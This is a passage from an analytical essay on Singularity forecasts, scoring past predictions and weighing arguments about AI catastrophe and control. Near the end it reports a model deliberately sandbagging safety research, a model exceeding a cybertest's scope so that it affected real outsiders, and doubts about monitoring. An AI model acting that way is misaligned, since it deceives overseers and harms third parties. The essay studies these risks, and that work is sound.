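where C is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year y. He put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a level the curve reaches in about 2023. By 2049, $1,000 would buy the power of ten billion brains. Kurzweil pointed out that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter on such a steep curve. Near 2023, an error of a factor of ten moves the date by only about three years.

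Hardware has fallen behind Kurzweil's projection. Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card of 2022 cost $1,599 and did about 83 trillion standard calculations per second, so $1,000 bought about 1/400 of the computing power he estimated for the brain. His curve had reached that level in about 2016. AI models can use less precise, faster arithmetic, which narrows the gap but does not close it. The shortfall did little to delay AI, because developers built very large data centres instead of waiting for a brain's worth of computing to cost $1,000.

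Kurzweil based his date for the Singularity, 2045, on his own judgement, not on these equations. He expected that by 2029 scientists would work out the principles of the human brain and a machine would pass the Turing test by convincing a judge that it was human. He thought biotechnology, nanotechnology and other fields would then need until 2045 to mature.

Small changes to the equations can also change the prediction greatly. Moravec told Kurzweil that independent inventions multiply one another's effects, so computing power (V) should rise much faster than in proportion to knowledge (W). If V equals W, growth is exponential, but if V equals W², computing power becomes infinite at a definite date. Any exponent above 1 has this effect, as does any r above 1 in the equation for self-improvement. Moravec noted that such a curve might look exponential for a while before it shot up, so past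 data may fit curves with and without an infinite endpoint about equally well. Kurzweil acknowledged that the difference between a "wall" and a "surge" came from a rather subtle difference in assumptions.

More called Kurzweil's analysis the most persuasive he had seen, but history since the Enlightenment had made him wary of arguments that something must happen by a particular time. He objected that technologies advance at different speeds and that the slower ones hold back the faster, citing programming tools, which had improved slowly for decades. Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar bought doubled every year. He meant to show that software was improving exponentially too, but his estimates support More's point, because a project that needs both better software and faster hardware must wait for the software.

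More had no way of modelling these brakes, and said they might delay the change by two years or by twenty. He would say only that a Singularity, in his sense of a Surge, would come no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. Kurzweil observed that their estimates were about five years apart. The date mattered to More in practice because someone who expects 25 more years of ordinary life has less reason to save heavily than someone who expects 50.

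### Choosing the curve

In his 1998 comment, Chislenko questioned how forecasters choose which trend to project. They first charted population, which for some time grew along a curve that pointed to infinity. When population growth slowed, they charted energy use, and when that slowed too, they turned to expansion into space and then to computer memory and speed. He thought people naturally watch the quantities that are about to peak, because these are the hottest trends of the moment, and then see all earlier history as preparation for them. He considered projecting a trend without analysing what drives it only a mental exercise. As an example, he recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as an average giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

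AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* records that Eder had already argued for 2035 in 1993, based on computer hardware and world population growth, which pointed to a singularity around that year. But population growth had been slowing since the 1960s. Eder also helped write the FAQ's answer on timing, so its 2035 date is hardly independent support for his own.

The FAQ describes another such curve. If people score historical events by importance and count only those above some threshold, the events crowd towards the present, and the best-fitting curve reaches infinity in the near future. The FAQ concedes that the crowding could be a selection effect, since people remember recent events better and may overrate them.

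People still predict dates for the Singularity, perhaps partly in jest. The blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* fits a curve that rises to infinity at a specific date to each of five measures of AI progress, then takes its date from the only measure whose data follow such a curve. Someone who tries enough measures will probably find one that does.

Vinge agreed with Chislenko about the habit but defended his own choice of trend. He replied that powerful computers plausibly have a causal connection with superhuman intelligence, which gives an objective reason to treat hardware as special. The history of AI since then supports him, because progress has depended on enormous increases in computing power. Chislenko expected people to lose interest in computing power soon, but 28 years later they have not. One of his peaks did arrive, when the clock speed of single processors levelled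 off and manufacturers began using many processors at once. Sandberg had described that possibility in 1998. But the causal connection shows only that more computing power helps, and Vinge could not say how much would be enough.

### Scoring the forecasts

In September 1998 Hanson told the extropians list that timing was now the central issue. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might create superhuman minds and a world that is very hard to imagine if they kept improving their technology for a billion years. Vinge expected superhuman minds within a few decades and the transformed world within a few years after that. Hanson thought few people would endorse such a radical claim, and he complained that Vinge still needed to argue for a fast transition even if he was willing to consider a slower one.

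Several of the dates have now passed. The table counts a forecast as missed if its deadline passed without the event and as open if the deadline is still ahead, whether the forecaster is an advocate or a sceptic.

| Forecaster | Expected event | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
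| Eder, 1993 | Singularity | 2035 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity | 2021 | Missed |
| Eder, McCluskey and Munafo, about 1998 | Near edge of the Singularity | About 2035 | Open |
| Broderick, 1998 | The "Spike", his name for the Singularity | About 2050, perhaps as early as 2020 | Open |
| Hanson, June 1998 | Economy doubling within four years or less | Possibly by about 2050 | Open |
| Hanson, September 1998 | A wider variety of minds, including uploads | Probably by about 2100 | Open; AI but no uploads |
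| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Singularity | By 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | A brain's computing power for $1,000 | About 2023 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | Machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | Singularity | About 2045 | Open |
| More, 2002 | Surge | 2020 to 2100, best guess about 2050 | Open |

Yudkowsky's 1996 date came from a simple model, according to AI Impacts. In the version Hanson quoted to the list, computers as capable as people take over the design of faster computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, and the one after takes six months, because the computers think twice as fast after each doubling. The times add up to four years, after which speed is infinite. When Hanson pointed out that adding researchers had never shortened the doubling time in this way, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the model to illustrate feedback,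 never to describe a plausible scenario.

Yudkowsky's best-known dates are missing from the table because he did not offer them as forecasts. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set 2010 as the target for finishing a self-improving AI and preferred 2005, but said that this was "not the most likely date". He wanted the AI to come first because he feared that nanotechnology could destroy humanity. His 2001 statement that the range went up to 2020 was a forecast, and it failed.

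Every failed prediction came from an advocate and was too early. The sceptics' predictions haven't failed, but they gave few dates and very wide ranges. More's range covers eighty years, so he deserves little credit for not having been proved wrong yet.

More also forecast the order of events, but less accurately. He thought it fairly likely that people would achieve very long lives before superintelligence, but AI has since advanced much faster than the treatment of ageing. He also thought superintelligence was more likely to come from computer networks or from people closely joined to machines than from a single AI. Kurzweil's route through a complete understanding of the brain looks no better, since developers built today's AI without one.

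### Vinge's window

In 1993, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist by 2023, that the intelligence itself would appear between 2005 and 2030, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He named the years 2005 and 2030 because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, and a prediction that always stayed thirty years away could never be proved wrong.

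*The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) kept to the predicted schedule and set a demanding standard for the event, requiring creatures that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". By that standard, the Singularity has not happened. AI has proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but the best models still rank research proposals worse than human experts do. By a looser test, such as surpassing all humans at some of the hardest intellectual work, the Singularity has already come, within the predicted window, but the human era has not ended.

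Vinge also described what people should see if he was wrong, so his prediction can be checked before 2030. In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagined a future in which large software projects fail more and more spectacularly, so nobody can make use of better hardware. Demand for it falls, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends without reaching a physical limit. The opposite has happened so far. Software can use all the hardware that AI companies can buy, and they have committed to buying far more.

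Vinge also said in 1998 that one sign of success would be that the most effective research organisations no longer suffered crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. AI agents now do some of that work, though people still direct it. Together, these signs make his window look much more plausible than it did in 1998 or 2010, and somebody could plausibly build Good's ultraintelligent machine within it.

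If Vinge's date proved correct, that would be weaker evidence for his method than it seems, because the dates in the table run from 2000 to about 2100 and some forecaster was likely to look right whenever in this century the event came. His views on how it would happen have been less accurate. In September 1998 he told the list that the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained distribution", meaning intelligence arising across vast numbers of small connected devices. Instead, AI improved over several years in large data centres.

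### The goldfish and the wall

Vinge also claimed that humans cannot understand the future beyond the Singularity. In 1993 he wrote of an "opaque wall across the future", and in a 1995 *Wired* interview (extract archived by Elon University) he called what lies past that point "completely unknowable". He compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people.

Hanson replied that minds do not fall on a single scale where each can understand only those near its own level. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have language and general reasoning, and theories of logic and computation distinguish sharply between systems that can express a wide range of claims and systems that can't. A mind with this general ability can follow ideas it would never have thought of, given enough explanation. Groups can also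 understand things that no member does. Hanson accepted that the best account of future minds might need new concepts, but saw no reason why these couldn't be explained to people. He expected the future to get gradually harder to predict the further ahead people look, as it always has, with no point beyond which they can predict nothing.

The AI proofs of 2026 support Hanson's argument more against the claim that posthumans would be incomprehensible than against the claim that they would be unpredictable. Moshkovitz, for example, could judge the construction in the machine's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but neither she nor anyone else had foreseen it, and Vinge's wall concerned what people can know in advance.

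Hal Finney suggested on the list that people might predict some of what posthumans do without following their thoughts. He gave the example of a butterfly, which has no understanding of people but flees from large animals, and so escapes a person with a net. Its simple model of the world predicts human behaviour in the few respects that matter to it.

Bostrom argued that people could foresee much more than that. He noted that the claim of unpredictability is very strong, because it means that nobody can obtain the knowledge, not just that nobody has it yet. If it were true, people would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since they could not tell what any action would lead to. He thought the claim was false because a superintelligence would have goals and great power to achieve them. Its makers would choose those goals, and it would have no reason to change the most fundamental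 ones. For example, a superintelligence built solely to make park benches would fill the universe with them.

He called this the "track hypothesis". Only a few goals are likely to appeal to the most influential people when the first superintelligence appears. Each goal defines a state of the world that fulfils it as far as possible, and once events are heading towards one of these states, they will continue until they reach it. He was also fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, whatever its goals.

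Bostrom saw two limits to his argument. A person might know that a superintelligence wants the greatest possible pleasure and still be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would produce it. The makers might also give the machine a goal by mistake. The second limit is significant because methods for giving AI systems the intended values are still imperfect. If the makers cannot control the goal, a forecaster learns little from knowing what they want, though the prediction that a superintelligence will expand into space may still hold.

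Nielsen considered an event predictable to some extent whenever people have grounds for thinking one outcome more likely than another, as they did before Bill Clinton beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election. He then described limits that would apply to any mind. Relativity gives strong reasons to think that no signal can travel faster than light. In 1982 physicists noticed that quantum mechanics rules out any machine that copies unknown quantum states, although the facts they used had been known since the 1920s. Computer scientists had also proved that one problem, Succinct Circuit Value, has no efficient solution even on a quantum computer. More research could therefore reveal more about what a superintelligence cannot do.

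Research has since done so, with help from AI. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Unless those turn out to be easy, a superintelligence would face the same limit. Nielsen admitted that such constraints are arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about politics, society or the economy. His argument shows that the future isn't completely unknowable, but it leaves most of what people would want to know uncertain.

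Sandberg complained that discussions often ended with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world after the Singularity. He thought this remark stopped inquiry just as "It is the Will of God" does for a religious believer, and that it also made people feel helpless. Hanson added that many of Vinge's admirers regularly rebuked anyone who attempted an analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those admirers.

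### Two modest claims

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He had no decisive argument against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years.

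Vinge described a superhuman whose conscious mind was no deeper than a person's, but whose vast unconscious processing would give it extraordinarily good intuition. People could imagine such a creature fairly easily, because their own conscious minds already depend on much mental work they never notice. Vinge also said that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that doing so would be a matter of life and death if the takeoff was soft.

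Hanson was mostly satisfied at first. He found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable" and moved the discussion on to timing. On 16 September Vinge repeated the two claims and added that they did not specify or restrict what the posthuman world would be like. Hanson replied the same day and gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle". He had built the whole discussion around Vinge because he believed Vinge had a specific concept and an analysis to support it. Now the concept seemed to mean only that big changes would follow superhuman minds. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast these changes would come, but he did not count them as part of the concept and would not defend them.

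Three days later another commentator, Mitchell Porter, said he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin. It had come up in favour of a superintelligence humans could not comprehend.

Hanson's complaint was a little unfair, because Vinge had used the analogy with evolution and simulation to explain why he expected great speed. But the two claims leave out almost everything that made the 1993 essay striking. They replace the window of 2005 to 2030 with "another few years" and the wall with a difference of degree. Hanson could accept both claims without changing any of his forecasts.

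Vinge clarified that he had never meant anything would become infinite, and he agreed that the word "singularity" wrongly suggested it. He also made a real concession, retreating from his published claim of "completely unknowable" to "less understandable." But he conceded this only for the sake of argument and still held his original belief. On 19 September he again told the list that the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human.

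Vinge moved between the two versions in his later talks. In 2005 he called what lies beyond the Singularity "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before" (Vinge, 2005), which is close to the modest claim. In 2007 he said that events after it were as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm. In 2010 he said that no one had learned more about the world after the Singularity, because the most intelligent beings in it would be beyond human understanding, but he thought people might have learned more about the years leading up to it.

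## Does doubt about the Singularity weaken the case for AI catastrophe?

Doubts about the Singularity weaken a warning of AI catastrophe only as far as the warning depends on a sudden change or a single dominant machine. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to bring about the Singularity as early as he could, but by 2023 he was warning that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone. The sceptics had developed their arguments against people who hoped for a Singularity, and some, including More, later disputed the warnings too.

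### From hope to warning

In the 1990s, Yudkowsky later recalled, he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it, so he saw little moral danger in hurrying. He gave up this assumption over the next few years. On his website, he calls everything he produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete". This includes his 1998 reply to More, *The Singularitarian Principles* and *The Plan to Singularity*.

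Yudkowsky also summarizes his newer argument on the website. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and knows what he would do after taking it. Yudkowsky argues that a mind able to modify itself precisely will similarly protect its current goals. The goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself may therefore determine the whole future, and if they are wrong, greater intelligence will not correct them. He still expected an intelligence explosion, but no longer expected it to go well by default.

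The argument applies less directly to today's AI models, which cannot edit themselves precisely. Their developers change them through training, and the results often surprise the developers.

Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for such warnings. In *Existential Risks*, he classified risks by how many people they affect, how badly, and how probable they are. An existential risk is global in scope and terminal in intensity. He added that a risk is more serious if people's actions can substantially change its probability. By this rule, a slower takeoff could make AI less dangerous but make work on the danger more worthwhile, because people would have more chances to affect the outcome.

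Yudkowsky's public warnings became much starker. *AI Apocalypse* (2023) summarises his case that AI companies had no adequate plan for surviving superhuman AI, and that finding one might take decades, far longer than the six-month pause others were proposing. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

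### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, who chaired Humanity+ and was building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, also criticized this position. The Singularity Institute had helped fund his OpenCog project in 2008 and had given him the title of director of research, though OpenCog was the only part of its research he directed. In a 2010 essay on the IEET's website, he rejected what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that building advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe, or something close to it, would very probably end the human race.

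Goertzel wrote the essay after supporters of the idea filled the comments on his blog. Several hoped his project would fail, and one compared going ahead without certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for the idea, so he put one together himself from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
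- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon come to have little respect for them.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- Unless the AGI was provably friendly from the start, a hard takeoff will very probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed from these premises. He found the first reasonably plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some sympathy for other minds. He disputed the second because human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, which suggested to him that they are robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that point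 to be fairly gradual. He had no firm estimate for the fourth premise and expected to get one from experiments with early AGIs.

He also doubted that anybody could build a provably safe AGI. A proof would rest on present-day physics, which scientists may revise. It would also require someone to turn "safety" into an exact mathematical goal, although people understand their own values largely through experience and empathy. He suspected that any general intelligence running on a realistic amount of computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. His own design for a goal-preserving AGI, called GOLEM, needed far too much computing power to be practical.

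Goertzel proposed building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, studying their ethics and abilities, and developing a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies. In the meantime, he worried more about malicious people using early AGIs than about a hard takeoff. He also thought delay would do harm, since AGI could help cure diseases that kill people every day.

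Readers sympathetic to the institute replied that Goertzel had misdescribed the second premise. They worried less that nearly correct values would drift than that programmers would underestimate how complex those values are and fail to put them into the machine at all. If so, it offers little comfort that human values survive change among humans. Another reader argued that if Goertzel expected his AGI to settle on the right goals before a takeoff, he was working on Friendly AI himself, and the real dispute was whether his method would succeed. Goertzel continued the argument with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). They began with views they shared, including that involuntary death is bad and that technology can prevent it.

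AI has since developed much more as Goertzel proposed than as the institute wished. Companies built early systems without any proof of safety and then studied how they behaved. The first premise describes these systems badly, because a model trained on human writing is far from a random pick among possible minds. But Goertzel's reassurance about a hard takeoff covered only the period before AI matched a highly intelligent human. AI is now well past that point in mathematics, so his essay gives less reason for confidence about the coming years than it did in 2010.

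### More and Wood

Some transhumanists objected to treating superintelligence mainly as a danger. A 2015 essay published by the IEET called Bostrom's concept of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it was precautionary instead of "proactionary". Max More had coined that word for his principle that people should be free to innovate and should weigh the harm of forbidding a technology as carefully as the harm of allowing it. He applied this outlook to AI in his 2023 essay *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*.

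David Wood replied within months in *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023), which sets out the main points of More's case. He first objected that More seemed to leave humanity only two choices, either to be frightened into stopping advanced AI or to appreciate its benefits and hurry to obtain them. Wood wanted a third course, responsible development. He compared humanity to travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river and can look for a better crossing or build a bridge before they go on.

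The two men also calculated the risk differently. More had taken eight conditions from an essay by Rohit Krishnan. *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it* offers an equation for AI risk modelled on the Drake equation. For a catastrophe to happen, the AI must have real intelligence and an alien morality, and be agentic (able to pursue its own goals), able to act in the world, uncontrollable, unique, self-improving and deceptive. Multiplying the eight probabilities gives a small number, about 0.4% if each is 50%.

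Wood replied that AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, including bad configuration, hacking, design flaws and unforeseen interactions with other AIs. He argued that people should therefore add the probabilities of these causes instead of multiplying them.

Neither operation is enough alone. Multiplying is correct for a single route to disaster, provided that every condition is really necessary and that each probability takes the earlier conditions into account. An AI that deceives people is more likely to be uncontrollable, for instance, so treating the two as independent makes the product too small. Adding is roughly correct across separate routes when each is improbable. But each of Wood's routes also needs several things to go wrong, and he says himself that a catastrophe would take adverse developments in two or more of his factors. The probability of at least one disaster, if the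 routes are independent, is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where each p is the product of the conditions along one route. Four routes that each need three conditions, all at 50%, give a risk of 41%. These figures are invented, but they show that the structure of the calculation can matter a hundred times more than anyone's confidence about a single condition.

Much therefore depends on whether all eight of More's conditions are necessary. A few months earlier, Wood had listed his own minimum conditions in *What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?* The software must be able to affect the world and to reach, directly or indirectly, something that can seriously harm people. It must act in ways people may not understand, anticipate their attempts to stop it, and move quickly or stealthily enough to do its damage before they switch it off. Wood explicitly left out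 a fast takeoff. Software can act quickly without one, as a computer worm can act within seconds even if it took years to design. Wood's list also doesn't require the system to be unique or to improve itself.

Wood's case is therefore harder for a sceptic about the Singularity to answer. He asked anyone who dismissed the danger to show that all such software would stay reliably confined, remain within human understanding, fail to predict human countermeasures, or choose by itself to avoid serious harm. One common answer is that people will merge with their machines. Wood doubted that people could improve as fast as software that doesn't have to fit inside a skull. He added that some of the world's most dangerous people are already far more intelligent than average.

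Their last disagreement was about regulation. More argued that precautionary rules treat an innovation as guilty until proven innocent, which prevents people from learning by trial and error. Wood accepted trial and error where a failure would do local harm, but not where it could ruin everybody. More's doubts about the Singularity help his case against precautionary rules more than they help his arithmetic. If AI improves gradually, most dangerous faults should first appear in weaker systems, whose failures people can survive and learn from. This argument fails for faults that appear only in systems strong enough to do irreversible damage.

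### Five premises

The classic case for AI catastrophe combines five claims: AI becomes capable enough to defeat human efforts to stop it, some of this AI has goals that would harm people, AI goes from harmless to dangerous very quickly, one system outgrows all the others, and people fail to correct their mistakes in time. More's Surge and Hanson's widely shared growth affect these claims differently.

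| Premise | If AI surges without a sudden break | If many projects grow together |
|---|---|---|
| Great capability | Unchanged, but may come later | Unchanged |
| Harmful goals | Unchanged, with more time to find them | Unchanged; projects may share the same fault |
| Speed | Much weaker | Unchanged |
| Dominance by one system | Somewhat weaker | Much weaker |
| Failure to correct errors in time | Weaker if people use the time | Could go either way |

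Speed and dominance matter mainly because they make errors hard to correct. A sudden takeoff leaves no time to notice a mistake, and nobody can undo one once a system is dominant. Someone who refutes both scenarios has removed two reasons to expect correction to fail, but still has to show that people would correct the errors.

A made-up calculation shows how much ruling out a fast takeoff can change the risk. Suppose there is a 90% chance of sufficiently capable AI and, given that, a 30% chance that it has harmful goals. Suppose also that fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and that people fail to correct those goals 90% of the time in a fast takeoff and 20% of the time in a slow one. The total risk is then about 15%, and ruling out a fast takeoff lowers it to about 5%. But if people would fail 60% of the time even in a slow takeoff, ruling out a fast one lowers the risk only from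 about 20% to 16%. So the sceptics' arguments can eliminate most of the estimated risk or only a little of it, depending on how well institutions deal with slow problems.

Shared growth need not be slow, either, and fast growth would leave human regulators very little time. If Hanson's economy doubled every month, it would double as many times in a year as an economy with a 15-year doubling time does in 180 years. A law that took two years to pass would take effect after 24 doublings, when the economy was some 17 million times larger.

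The widely shared growth he describes could make errors easier to correct, since rival developers have reason to expose one another's failures and one AI can help restrain another. It could also make errors harder to correct if no developer dares to stop while the others continue. Developers also share standards and methods, and faults in these can spread between projects, so many AIs might fail in the same way.

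Wood made a related point in his 2025 review of *More Everything Forever*, a book by the science writer Adam Becker. According to the review, which appears on the same blog as Wood's *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), Becker spends many pages showing that exponential trends such as Moore's law slow down or stop, and concludes that superintelligence is imaginary. Wood replied that progress only has to reach the point where AIs improve the design of further AIs, whatever the exact shape of the curve. He called this a tipping point that would bring huge new uncertainty. He is right that slower progress can still become dangerous. But such a tipping point is close to the intelligence explosion, and his 2023 conditions are easier to defend because they don't depend on a tipping point.

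Wood also objected that Becker moved from being uncertain about the chance of doom to being unconcerned about it. Goertzel had warned against the opposite mistake, writing that showing something scary to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. Both points are correct, so sceptics and people who are alarmed still need to estimate the probability.

### Slow routes to disaster

AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways without a sudden takeoff or a single dominant machine. *The Oligarch Control Problem* describes a future in which AGI does almost every job better than people do. Most people then have no economic value and depend on the few who own the AGI systems. Even owners who aren't especially bad would put their own security first, because they would fear being attacked or overthrown. This could happen over decades, with AI that does exactly what its owners want.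 Wood thinks it will be far easier to prevent while ordinary people still have some leverage.

Wood does not expect rivals, whether owners or superintelligences, to keep one another safely in check. Each might strike first for fear that a further advance would give another a brief but decisive advantage. His argument challenges anyone who finds Hanson's forecast reassuring. But it is less certain than his wording suggests, since nuclear powers have faced a similar temptation for decades without a nuclear war between them. A technology that changes every few months would, however, put more strain on such a balance.

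Slow adoption could make mistakes harder to undo. Companies that have rebuilt their work around AI would probably need years to learn to work without it, so the friction that More expects to delay AI's benefits would also delay its removal. A hospital or power company that discovered a serious fault in its AI might have no staff left who could take over.

Another slow danger is sabotage of AI safety research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. No single result would look alarming, but a company that relied on such a model for its safety research could be wrongly confident in its methods for years.

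The 2015 IEET essay also said that a disaster might kill a large part of humanity without killing everyone, and called this much more likely than extinction. Such a disaster would still be a catastrophe, even though it would not meet the strictest definition of an existential risk.

### How well can anyone rule out harmful goals?

If speed and dominance are doubtful, the case for catastrophe depends more on whether AI systems would have harmful goals and whether people could detect them. Goertzel's programme of building and studying early systems has now produced some evidence on both questions.

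In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a test in which it asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and the test ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its general release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of the 43 runs, the model exceeded the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

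A model can do this without any wish to harm if it pursues its task and ignores limits that the testers took for granted. The lack of malice is only partly reassuring, because Wood's conditions for a catastrophe do not include malice. The incident also partly supports More's view of trial and error, since the institute found the problem, published it and stopped enabling internet access by default. Companies may still be slow to learn from such incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders came from misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

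Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published the same month, assesses the danger from misalignment in its models, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what their developers intend. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from misalignment Anthropic knows about is small, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It rates the overall danger "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

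METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring seemed weaker than the public evidence had suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

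The review is therefore evidence against an imminent catastrophe from the models of July 2026, but it gives little support to the expectation that harmful goals will be easy to find. It also attributes the present safety of AI to limited capabilities, and More, Hanson, Goertzel and Yudkowsky all expect AI to become far more capable. A slower rise in capability gives evaluators more time, but this helps only if their methods improve faster than the models do.

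The commentary on Anthropic's report notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, so the models now score too well for the tests to measure further progress. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much fuller access to company data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low. The review also considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

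The obstacles to rapid change that More describes offer limited protection at this stage, because Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely to come from use of its models inside the company than from customers' use. Inside the company, a new model can start work without outside buyers or reorganised factories. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities and tendencies relevant to safety might change suddenly as models grow. This could happen within one laboratory even if the wider economy changed as gradually as More expects.

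## Is belief in the Singularity a form of religion?

The expectation that a superhuman machine will soon rescue or destroy humanity resembles much older expectations of a messiah and a last judgement. Several people who discussed Vinge's idea in 1998 made this comparison, and Hughes later developed it into a theory. The comparison describes some believers well, but a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. It therefore cannot replace the arguments about how fast the Singularity would happen, when, and how dangerous it would be.

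### The comparison in 1998

Brin placed Vinge's idea in a long tradition of hoping to reach a higher state of being. Most people with this hope, he wrote, had relied on prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline, but more recently some had turned to knowledge and skill, an approach he called "techno-transcendentalism". His examples included Marxists, Freudians, eugenicists, enthusiasts for nuclear power in the 1950s and for space colonies in the 1970s, and people who expected encryption and online anonymity to bring complete freedom. He noticed that people with such hopes often felt contempt for contemporary society, which he said was often unkind to "bright philosophers, or nerds".

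Brin nevertheless thought a singularity highly likely. "The alternative is simply too awful to accept," he wrote, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom could prevent disaster. He did cite rising education levels as evidence that wisdom was growing. But an awful alternative only gives people a reason to hope for a singularity. By treating it as a reason to expect one, Brin reasoned much like members of the tradition he had accurately described.

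Nuclear reactors and encryption, two of his examples, both worked, but neither transformed society as the enthusiasts had promised. This suggests little reason to doubt that people can build superhuman machines, but more reason to doubt that the machines will end poverty, conflict and death.

Broderick, who had written a book in favour of the idea, called it "a profoundly suspect suggestion" because people had heard similar prophecies before. He mentioned the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will take the faithful up to heaven before the end of the world. He also asked whether hope in the Singularity was any better than a "cargo-cult delusion". Cargo cults were movements on Pacific islands, and some of their followers built imitation airstrips, hoping that aircraft would bring them goods. Broderick called for "not reverence but hard thinking and public dialogue". He was equally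 suspicious of people who said that life would lose its sweetness without death. He called this "cowed consolation", the kind prisoners offer themselves when they see no chance of escape.

Max More thought the Singularity combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". He concluded that such an attractive idea needed critical examination, and he disputed its assumptions about speed without relying on the comparison to religion.

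### Passive Singularitarians

In a dialogue with Kurzweil published in 2002, More wrote that people readily attach themselves to beliefs that promise salvation, and he feared that the idea of the Singularity might become one of them. He thought the danger was greatest when people imagine the Singularity as a single moment that other people's work will inevitably bring about, because they may then feel no responsibility for the future. He called these people "Passive Singularitarians", although Yudkowsky's 2000 definition of a Singularitarian excluded them because it made action essential.

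Max More already saw something similar among advocates of much longer lives. A distressing number of them apparently did not exercise or eat healthily, and trusted medicine to cure ageing before they died. This was only his impression, but researchers could test it by comparing the habits of people who expect a cure with those of similar people who don't. He would welcome passive belief in the Singularity only if it replaced something much less reasonable. He also disliked Vinge's language about throwing away all the rules in the blink of an eye, which he thought came close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture".

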